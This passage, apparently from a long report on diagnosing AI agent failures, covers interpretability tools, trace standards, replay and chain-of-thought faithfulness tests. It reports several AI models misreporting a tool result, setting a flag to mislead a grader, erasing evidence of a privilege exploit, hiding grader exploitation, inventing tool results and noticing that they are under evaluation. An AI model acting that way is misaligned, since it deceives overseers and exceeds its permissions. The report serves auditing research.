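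L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't reward true statements, or even readable ones. The descriptions are in English because both copies first train on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A description could also sound like a report of reasoning because the training examples did.

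### Tests for invented content

The two copies might develop a private code that hides information in ordinary-looking sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them. The descriptions got themes right more often than details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether an individual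 claim was true.

These checks cover only claims that a reader can verify in the context. If a description of the booking agent's activations included "user's budget is $500", anyone could look for that number there. But the context has no text to compare with a claim like "the model regards the $300 limit as outdated". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply their rules of thumb to such claims too, which is reasonable but untested.

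*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether true accounts of activations score higher than false ones. Across 40 conversations, the true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, the alternatives were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified. The true account then scored higher in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. The paper's explanation is that a description can score well on reconstruction by capturing whatever distinguishes one activation from another, even if it is wrong about the thing an investigator cares about.

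Changing how the verbalizer is trained helps somewhat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train it on the range of activations compatible with a description instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of invented claims in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, add a reward for claims that a judge model can verify. Accuracy improved substantially when they used the reward for the last 50 rounds of training, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. Both improvements are in claims that can be checked against the text, so they may not extend to claims about reasoning.

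### What developers found in transcripts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to run code for the answer. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

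Someone with only the trace could see the mismatch but would have to guess its cause. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later used that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They then built an attribution graph, which showed features for "ends with 91" active on the original problem and outcompeting an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The graph is a useful check because it is built from features and gradients instead of generated sentences. It supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but gives much weaker support to the interpretation that the model registered the discrepancy when it misreported the result.

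The same audit examined early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka", the obvious cue, with "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. The NLA's descriptions led the researchers to the hypothesis, and the training data confirmed it independently.

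Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reprint a case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited them and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA descriptions did, and they described the variable as a way to mislead one. To test whether such a representation could affect behaviour, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a toy task in which the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt described a reward for even ones. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edit into a steering direction, and applied it at one token. Odd answers became much more common. This is causal evidence, but it comes from a different model in a setting the researchers call brittle. They also could not reproduce the original behaviour through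 Anthropic's public service.

Bazzani and Mossing report on a separate investigation of an early version of Mythos Preview, which devised an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLAs described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also trained a sparse autoencoder at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to find which features mattered causally. The feature labels included "avoiding suspicion". Bazzani and Mossing add that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs showed apparent reasoning about a grader in cases where neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

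The most systematic comparison of internal readings with written output concerns evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used transcripts from 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, with transcripts from real use as a control. They generated a description at each of 50 random response tokens per transcript, and flagged the transcript if a grading model found evaluation awareness in any of the descriptions. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 per cent.

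The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The method also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts flagged moved as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. More realistic prompts never raised this share, though several of the decreases were within noise.

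*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post, gives 26 per cent for a coding benchmark and under 1 per cent for ordinary Claude.ai traffic as the rates at which Claude thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against interpreting the figures this way and recommend the measure only for comparing conditions. The rates also don't show how strongly a model represents a test. Flagging a transcript on any one of 50 descriptions magnifies small error rates, so a false alarm in one description per thousand would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts.

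### From a reading to a reason

In each of these cases, the investigators wanted to know why a model did something, and one test of an answer is whether it helps someone predict what the model would do under different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) presents a large set of such predictions built from real behaviour. The paper's system samples 30 responses to a prompt, flags an unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and counts how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

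Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions over the transcript alone, for either of the two main target models. The result was the same when they replaced Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when they tuned the prompts overnight.

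The tools changed individual predictions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Their outputs usually included both the edited element and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. A judge model found an explicit causal statement in the NLA outputs for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. For the $460 fare, the descriptions might include "$500 budget" and "selecting the $460 flight" without indicating whether the first led to the second.

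The readings can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit its grader's biases while hiding that it did so. With NLAs, the agent could identify the root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The task depended on finding a hidden concept, which NLAs do well, whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked about the effect of a change. They also excluded patching and steering, which would have come close to running the experiment itself.

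Bazzani and Mossing found a similar divide on Qwen3-8B. In multi-turn clerical tasks with a broken tool, the model sometimes invented a result without disclosing it, and NLA descriptions of the invented passages could contain phrases such as "mock license records". In another test, a judge read NLA descriptions to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and the improved NLA did no better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

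### Checking automated interpreters

Language models now label features, grade descriptions and run whole audits, so their reliability affects much of the evidence above. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of circuits that human researchers had already published. The agent designed its own patching experiments and made 6,382 tool calls over six tasks. Its explanations were competitive with the published ones, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in a single pass did about as well.

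Agreement with the published answer was a weak test, partly because some published answers were doubtful. For example, one component described as attending to the previous token gave that token the most attention in only 42 per cent of 150 examples. Claude had also memorised at least one of the circuits. When asked without any experiments, it listed the components and their roles, yet it never stated during the analysis that it recognised the task. Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results to see how much the experiments contributed. Accuracy fell sharply only when noise made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture. Memory therefore can't fully explain Claude's accuracy, but its accuracy at lower noise levels could reflect either memory or robust reasoning.

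Their alternative doesn't require a published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. The researchers swapped pairs of attention heads, components that move information between token positions, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They then scored each grouping by whether components were more interchangeable within groups than between them. On the best-known circuit, random groups scored −0.28, the published ones 0.21, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The swap test can expose a bad grouping, but it can't be used to check whether a good one is described correctly.

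### From one activation to a whole run

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single network layer would produce some five million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical for whole transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and a long coding session can be many times that length. Probes and sparse autoencoders take much less compute, so a team could scan the whole run with them and use NLAs and attribution graphs on only a few steps.

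Someone still has to choose those steps, and a bad choice can miss a signal that is visible in the model's own writing. In an evaluation that tests whether Opus 4.6 will resort to blackmail, descriptions of the 50 random tokens revealed evaluation awareness less often than the model's writing did. The written remark was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of the tokens beside it showed no sign of that awareness. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text so that one description could cover all of it. This helped detect invented tool results, where the signal runs through the whole passage, until the stretch became longer than the passage. It hurt the detection of secret words, which appeared mostly at the start of the model's turn. How much text to average over therefore depends on the kind of failure, which an investigator may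 not know in advance.

An NLA's output also depends on which layer it is trained on. In the audit of the model that exploited its grader, NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced text that mentioned the grader's biases, while text from those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the biases.

Tools trained on one version of a model may not work on the next. A probe's weights and an autoencoder's features refer to directions in one model's activations, and further training can move those directions or change their role. Some tools tolerate small changes. *Activation Oracles* applied its oracles to fine-tuned variants without retraining the oracles, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between related versions of Claude, though they say they didn't study it carefully. A team using such a tool would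 still have to retest it after each update and retrain it for a different model. Training NLAs takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for several open-weight models. With a hosted model, the travel company would need the developer to run any of these methods, and the developer would need the exact context from the step in question. The prompt-editing experiments of Karvonen and colleagues need no access to the model's internals and cost about one to two dollars per investigation. But they mostly concern single conversations, which are easy to rerun. To run similar experiments on the $460 booking, the company would first need a record complete enough to restart the run at the right step.

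## Recording, replaying and scoring a run

The travel company can't restart the $460 booking from a transcript of the conversation alone, because the transcript would look the same whether the $300 limit was in the model's context or the harness had removed it.

### What a trace has to contain

The most important item in a trace is the exact context for each model call, saved after the harness has inserted notes and cut or compacted the history. The trace also needs the model version and the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and sometimes a seed, a number that initialises the random draw. It should also include the arguments and result of each tool call, every memory read and write, and every message between agents. Raza and colleagues would add the alternatives the agent rejected and the guardrails it triggered, though a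 harness can log a rejected alternative only if the model wrote it down.

Each record also needs a link to the record of the step that started it. If the planning agent starts the booking agent, which then calls the payment tool, an investigator can follow the parent-child links from the payment back to the request. The links don't show what information passed between the steps, and they cover only a single run. The $500 note came from an earlier trip, so tracing it to its source requires an identifier stored with the note.

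OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for such records. Its basic unit is the span, which covers one operation. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a span as having a start time, an end time, a parent and a set of tags. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define spans for calling a model, running a tool, invoking an agent and similar operations. The third column below summarises the April 2026 versions of two OpenTelemetry documents, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

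| What to record | What it would reveal about the $460 fare | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context | Whether either limit reached the booking agent's model | Opt-in |
| Model version | Whether a rerun would use the same model | Requested model required if available; responding model recommended |
| Sampling settings | How the model drew its tokens | Temperature recommended; seed required if the request has one |
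| Tool arguments and results | Whether the search returned a fare under $300 | Opt-in |
| Memory reads | Whether an agent retrieved the $500 note | Retrieved documents are opt-in |
| Memory writes | Who saved the note, and when | No dedicated tag |
| Messages between agents | Whether the handoff contained the $300 limit | Opt-in, as part of a model's inputs and outputs |
| Parent-child links | Which agent started the purchase | Part of the span format |

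Much of what an investigator would want is therefore missing by default. OpenTelemetry explains that prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, and offers two ways to keep them. A team can put them on the spans, which suits testing before release, or store them elsewhere under separate access controls and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second option for production. With the default settings, the travel company's trace would show that the booking agent called its model, how many tokens it used and that it then ran the payment tool, but it would contain neither price limit. Even a company that opts in to recording messages may have incomplete contexts, because the conventions allow tracing software to truncate them.

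### What the standards leave out

The conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that routes and records calls to models. He says the newer drafts define memory operations and a planning operation, so some of the gaps in the table may be closing. He adds that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so planning, retrieval and tools that run inside the application need their own tracing code in the harness.

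The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what traces and spans don't fully capture, including memory items, the agent's reasons for tool calls, messages between agents and changes to the outside world. The conventions now include opt-in fields for some of these. Changes to the outside world are harder to record, because a payment tool may return "success" whether or not the airline issued a ticket. *Towards an Agent Operating System* adds that spans don't record how current a memory is, so a trace could show that an agent retrieved the $500 limit without showing that the limit was out of date.

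An agent's reasons are the hardest part of a record to add after the run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that, in general, nobody can faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning from its stored state, and proposes keeping a structured record of the reasoning alongside the usual logs. That record would preserve the reason the agent gave at the time, which is better than asking it afterwards, but it would still be only a self-report.

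### Replaying a run

Suppose the company suspects that the booking agent would have respected the $300 limit if the handoff had mentioned it. A replay could test this in four steps:

1. Restore the context, memory and tools to their state just before the booking agent received the handoff.
2. Run the agent from there many times without changes, and count how often it buys a fare above $300.
3. Add the limit to the handoff, change nothing else, and run it the same number of times.
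4. Compare the two rates.

The estimated effect is

Δ = P(over $300 | limit added) − P(over $300 | original handoff)

where both probabilities start from the same restored state. The unchanged runs are essential because the agent might sometimes choose a cheaper fare anyway. If it did so in half of them, one cheap booking after the edit would show very little.

Small numbers of runs can also mislead. Suppose the agent exceeds the limit in 6 of 10 unchanged runs and 2 of 10 edited ones. By Fisher's exact test, if the edit made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this unusual 17 per cent of the time (p = 0.17), so the company couldn't rule out luck. With 30 of 50 and 10 of 50, the rates are the same but p is below 0.001.

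Even an unchanged replay may not repeat the original run, partly because of sampling. Fixing the seed helps, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. The provider of a hosted model may also have updated or withdrawn the version the agent used.

Because fares change too, the harness has to give the agent the recorded search results instead of running a new search. This works only if the agent repeats searches that were recorded. If the edited handoff leads it to search for flights leaving a day later, the trace has no result for that search, and the company has to use the live service or a simulator. Either one adds a second difference between the original run and the replay, besides the edited handoff.

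Some actions can't be repeated. The company doesn't want to buy 50 tickets, for example, so it would replace the payment tool with a fake one. If the fake is unrealistic, the agent may treat the task as a test and behave differently. Edits can also create contexts that wouldn't occur naturally, such as a handoff with a $300 limit followed by a recorded message that assumes no limit. Deleting a memory entry can cause the same problem, and encrypted reasoning can complicate either kind of edit.

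Replay is still the most direct test available to a company that can't see activations. It estimates what tends to happen from a given state, which is usually what someone repairing the agent wants to know. It can't explain why the original run ended in one purchase when others were also likely.

### Language models as trace readers

An investigator can't replay every step of a long run with every possible change, so many teams now give the trace to another language model to narrow down what to replay. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, uses a judge model to check traces against rubrics, each a written description of a kind of failure. Newer tools try to identify the step where the run went wrong.

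Current models have difficulty finding the step where a run went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on long runs that ended in failure. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9 per cent of cases and came within three steps in 48.7 per cent. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 26.8 and 45.8 per cent. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, named the exact step in 17.9 and 19.1 per cent of these cases, respectively. No model was best in every domain, and the longest runs were the hardest. Newer models may do better, but a tool with this accuracy can only suggest where to look.

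Judges are better at labelling individual steps than at finding the first error in a run. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labelled 81.6 per cent of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8 per cent of runs. The paper suggests that one early mistake makes many later steps wrong, so a judge can identify later errors and still miss the first.

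*TrajAudit* (2026), a diagnosis tool for coding agents, found 54 to 57 per cent of errors that occurred in the middle of a run but only 19 to 26 per cent of those in the first fifth. When the mistake was in an early plan, the tool often identified the later step where the plan first had a visible effect. A similar tool might flag the payment for the $460 fare when the mistake was in the handoff.

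Scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable without a baseline. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) collected 116 runs with errors from AI systems doing scientific work, and 68.1 per cent of the first errors were at step 0, the first tool call. A program that always answers "step 0" would therefore score 68.1 per cent without reading the runs, and one that always picks the last step would score zero. According to the paper, the way the harness starts each run may partly explain this pattern.

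*RecordRoute* (2026) trained a model to locate errors. On benchmarks left out of training, the model found the exact step in 82 per cent of cases and did better than always guessing the last step on all 16. When the researchers left out whole agent frameworks (the software used to build the agents), its accuracy fell to 49.0 per cent over all runs, against 49.4 per cent for always guessing the last step, though it did better than a rival trained tool on seven of the eight frameworks. A company whose harness is unlike those in the training data would therefore have little reason to trust the 82 per cent figure.

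Benchmarks also differ in how they label errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) uses TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 OpenTelemetry traces in which people marked 841 errors, nearly six per trace. The location score is the share of the tool's reported errors that match a marked span, so a tool that reports few errors could score well while missing most of them. In other benchmarks, the tool must identify a single decisive step, and sometimes the agent responsible too. According to *CatchBench* (2026), one of these has 12,326 runs in which researchers planted the error. Planting the error makes the correct answer certain, but a planted error may be easier to notice than one the agent made itself. *CatchBench* compares eight judges on 126 cases, too few to tell them apart, because a sample of that size has a margin of error of up to about nine percentage points.

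A judge is probably best used to produce a short list of steps to replay. If it picks the handoff as the decisive step, the company can correct the handoff and replay the run to see whether the outcome changes, which the judge's written explanation can't establish.

### A test of six rubrics

Chaduvula and colleagues used Docent for a different purpose. They wanted to know which kinds of violation go with failure, and whether reading traces explains agents better than older attribution methods do. They ran an agent based on o4-mini on 50 tasks from TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents rebook and cancel flights for customers, and one based on GPT-4.1 on 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 then read each trace, without access to the outcome, and decided whether the agent had violated each of six rubrics. The percentages they published for the airline tasks correspond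 to these counts:

| Rubric violated | Failed runs (of 19) | Successful runs (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 12 (63%) | 13 (42%) |
| Error awareness and recovery | 13 (68%) | 21 (68%) |
| State tracking consistency | 10 (53%) | 6 (19%) |
| Tool correctness | 6 (32%) | 14 (45%) |
| Tool choice accuracy | 5 (26%) | 9 (29%) |
| Plan adherence | 4 (21%) | 4 (13%) |

An agent violates the state-tracking rubric when its picture of the task no longer matches the real situation, for example because it is still applying an old constraint. This rubric stands out because the violation appeared in 52.6 per cent of failures and 19.4 per cent of successes, a ratio of 2.7. The agent succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs with the violation and 73.5 per cent of runs without it.

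According to the abstract, state tracking inconsistency "reduces success probability by 49%". That is a relative reduction, and the absolute difference is 36 percentage points. "Reduces" is also too strong, because the researchers observed the violations without causing or correcting any. For example, a complicated rebooking could make an agent more likely both to lose track of the state and to fail for some other reason.

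All the airline percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's table of results gives 28 and 22. No whole number of runs out of 28 or 22 would produce 52.6 or 19.4 per cent.

Fisher's exact test on the counts of 10 in 19 and 6 in 31 gives p = 0.027, which would look like reasonable evidence if the researchers had chosen this rubric in advance. They tried six rubrics, so it was more likely that at least one would stand out by chance. The simplest correction is to multiply p by six, which gives 0.16. This correction is conservative, and with only 50 runs a real effect could easily fail to pass it.

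The discrepancy could matter more if the flags are right but three of the 31 successes were really failures. In that case, p rises to 0.13 before any correction if none of the three runs had a state tracking violation, and falls below 0.001 if all three did. The result is a good reason to examine state tracking in a larger set of runs, but it doesn't establish how much state tracking matters.

The AssistantBench results support few conclusions, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. (The paper reports an accuracy of 17.39 per cent, while two in 33 is 6 per cent. Partial credit for incomplete answers might explain the difference.) Chaduvula and colleagues highlight tool choice, which GPT-5 flagged in 15 of the 31 failures and neither success, and call such errors decisive. But if the flags were unrelated to success, there would still be a 29 per cent chance that neither successful run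 had one. GPT-5 also flagged both successes for intent alignment, so the same reasoning would lead to the implausible conclusion that an agent has to depart from the user's goals to succeed.

The comparison with attribution methods is weaker than it sounds because the researchers measured different things for the classifiers and the agents. For classifiers that sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT, they measured how stable the ranking of important words was when they altered the text slightly. The correlation was 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a small neural network. For the agents, they trained a separate model to predict success from the six rubric verdicts, then used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to measure how much each verdict contributed to the prediction. Intent alignment contributed most (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and tool correctness (0.415).

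SHAP explained a predictor whose only inputs were six yes-or-no labels for the whole run, without the agent's context, tool results or memory. No method could find the faulty step from those labels alone. The experiment shows that scores for a whole set of runs can't diagnose a single run, as Chaduvula and colleagues also conclude. It didn't test attribution on the text or tool results behind a particular action.

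The experiment measured how often GPT-5's verdicts coincided with failure, not whether GPT-5 found the right step. The researchers acknowledge that the judge is subjective, that the method depends on complete traces, and that the conclusions are mainly correlational. They recommend replay as a further check, but Docent offered limited support for automated replay experiments.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

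Whatever method a team uses, someone else should be able to check the result. Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet (MEP) containing an explanation, the evidence behind it, and signs of how far to trust it. For the $460 fare, the explanation might be that the handoff omitted the limit. The evidence would include the traveller's request, the handoff and the booking agent's context. The signs of trustworthiness could include the results of replaying the run with a corrected handoff. A reader could then see whether the company had tested its explanation or had only found one that fitted the evidence.

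Raza and colleagues describe a larger packet that a harness would assemble for each decision. It holds a summary of the plan with rejected alternatives, references to the evidence, tool inputs and outputs, any guardrails the agent triggered, timestamped signatures, and estimated energy use. In their design, a gate checks the packet before releasing the decision. The gate rejects a packet if a signature is missing, the trace doesn't match its hash (a short code computed from the contents), the plan and trace agree too little, or the disparity between groups of people is too large. A failed check alerts a person and reverses the action.

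These checks would catch tampering and some departures from the plan, but they might let the $460 purchase through. If the $300 limit was already missing from the plan, the trace would match the plan, and a valid signature would show only that nobody had changed the record since the harness signed it. The gate would also have to run before the payment, because the airline might not refund the ticket.

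### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties don't yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, recent amendments delayed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

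An ordinary flight-booking agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 describes the purposes of the logs but doesn't generally require them to include prompts, model versions, memory writes or handoffs. A company could therefore keep logs that meet the legal standard and still be unable to replay a run. Raza and colleagues also identify coordination between agents as a gap in current regulation.

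## Testing whether stated reasoning and plans drive actions

Suppose the company has a complete record of the $460 booking, and the booking agent's chain of thought contains the line "The budget is $500, so this fare is fine." The line fits the purchase, but the model could have chosen the flight first and written the line to match. To test whether the line influenced the choice, the company has to change something and see whether the booking changes.

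### Three meanings of "plan"

An agent's written plan is text, such as a task list or a sentence beginning "First I'll search for". Its internal plan is whatever the model's activations may encode about later steps. "Plan" can also mean the sequence of actions the agent takes, which the harness can log.

An agent's stated reasoning, its activations and its actions can each differ from the others. The booking agent might write that it will compare three fares when its activations already favour one of them. Its activations might indicate a purchase that never happens, because the search returns nothing or the harness blocks the payment. It might also write that it will check with the traveller before paying, and then pay without checking.

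Written plans and actions are the easiest to compare, because both are in the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared them for coding agents in real use. They sorted planned steps and tool calls into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the planned sequence, L is the logged one, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order. For a plan of read, write, run and a log of read, run, write, the longest shared series has two steps, so the divergence is 1/3. Across 2,646 sessions, the mean divergence was 0.357, and the agents did not carry out 27.7 per cent of their planned steps.

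These figures are rough. An agent that reads the wrong file still gets credit for reading, which hides some departures from the plan. In a hand check, about a fifth of the planned steps that a language model had extracted weren't in the text, which could add false departures. A departure can also be the right choice, such as when a file shows that the bug is elsewhere. Departures didn't predict whether developers later changed the agent's code.

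Even perfect agreement between an agent's plan and its actions wouldn't show that the plan caused the actions, so plan-adherence rubrics can't show this either. If an agent writes "search, then book" and does exactly that, the user's request may have produced both the plan and the actions.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of written reasoning needs no access to activations:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
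2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the rate is 25 per cent.

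*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) ran this test on two models that are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, reports the earlier results as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers:

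| Method | All hints | Hints about a professor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Phrase search, then a panel of three models | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 69.7% | 53.9% |

A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the professor's opinion was a reason for the answer. The method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel but seventh with Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 per cent with the panel and 74.8 per cent with Claude, both far above the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported, though the prompts and the model version also differed. Claude's stricter question is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but its answer is still a judgement based on reading the text.

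An investigator who reads only a model's final answers would miss many of its acknowledgements of a hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases, these words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any, although 93 per cent of its chains of thought did. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because words on the list such as "source" and "sequence" can turn up by chance in long reasoning.

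Planted hints are artificial, but reasoning can also mislead without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that took illogical shortcuts without acknowledging them. The researchers asked the models to grade their own reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its verified errors, which the researchers took as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also raised 40 false alarms across 69 questions, which weakens this evidence.

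A model can score low on the hint test even if its reasoning affected its answer, because the hint may have biased the answer through the reasoning. To test for this effect, researchers have to change the reasoning itself.

### Cutting, editing and swapping the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or replaced it with filler, then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the removed or altered text to reach it, although it may still have used that text in the original run.

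Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, adapted these tests to an agent that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Sometimes a background event switched a file's lock, and a message named the file but not whether it was now locked. The agent could always work out the file's current state from the history in its context.

Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 per cent of its attempts when it acted without reasoning, and in 1.4 to 2.3 per cent when it reasoned first. To find out whether the content mattered, the researchers took 400 saved histories and varied the text just before the command:

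| Text before the command | Attempts on locked files | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 49% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 47% |
| An accurate table of the locks | 32 of 101 | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 6% |

Extra text alone had almost no effect. The model often moved files that the table listed as locked, so having the lock information wasn't enough. The reasoning also seems to have helped by linking that information to a permitted command.

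The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning the model had written for each. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the original reasoning. With the swapped reasoning, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45). Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the outcome in at most two pairs.

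This is strong evidence that the action followed the text, at least for this model. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly in the first set of pairs but hardly responded to swaps when the lock had changed along the way. Both are small models from one developer, and neither would have written the transplanted chain of thought in that situation.

Small edits to the reasoning can give a false negative. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences that stated the lock, the action changed in just one pair, apparently because the rest of the reasoning still led to the old conclusion. If the travel company changed "$500" to "$300" in one line but left a later line such as "I'll buy the $460 fare", it could get the same booking and wrongly conclude that the reasoning was irrelevant.

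An agent can also act on a conclusion that its own reasoning doesn't support. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a social simulation carried out their stated decisions but often drew the wrong conclusions from their written reasoning. The measured mismatch between statement and action varied tenfold depending on how the researchers identified the decision. Having the agent mark its decision with an explicit tag is safer than having a program search free text for the last matching phrase.

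### Resampling one sentence

Editing reasoning by hand may produce text the model would never write. Resampling avoids this by having the model write the alternative. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) and *Thought Branches* (Macar et al., 2026) use resampling to measure the influence of single reasoning steps.

For the line about the $500 budget, the company would restore the context and the reasoning up to that point. It would keep the line and let the agent continue 100 times, then remove the line and have the model write a new sentence and continue, again 100 times. Suppose the runs end like this (the numbers are invented):

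| Final action | Line kept | Line resampled |
|---|---|---|
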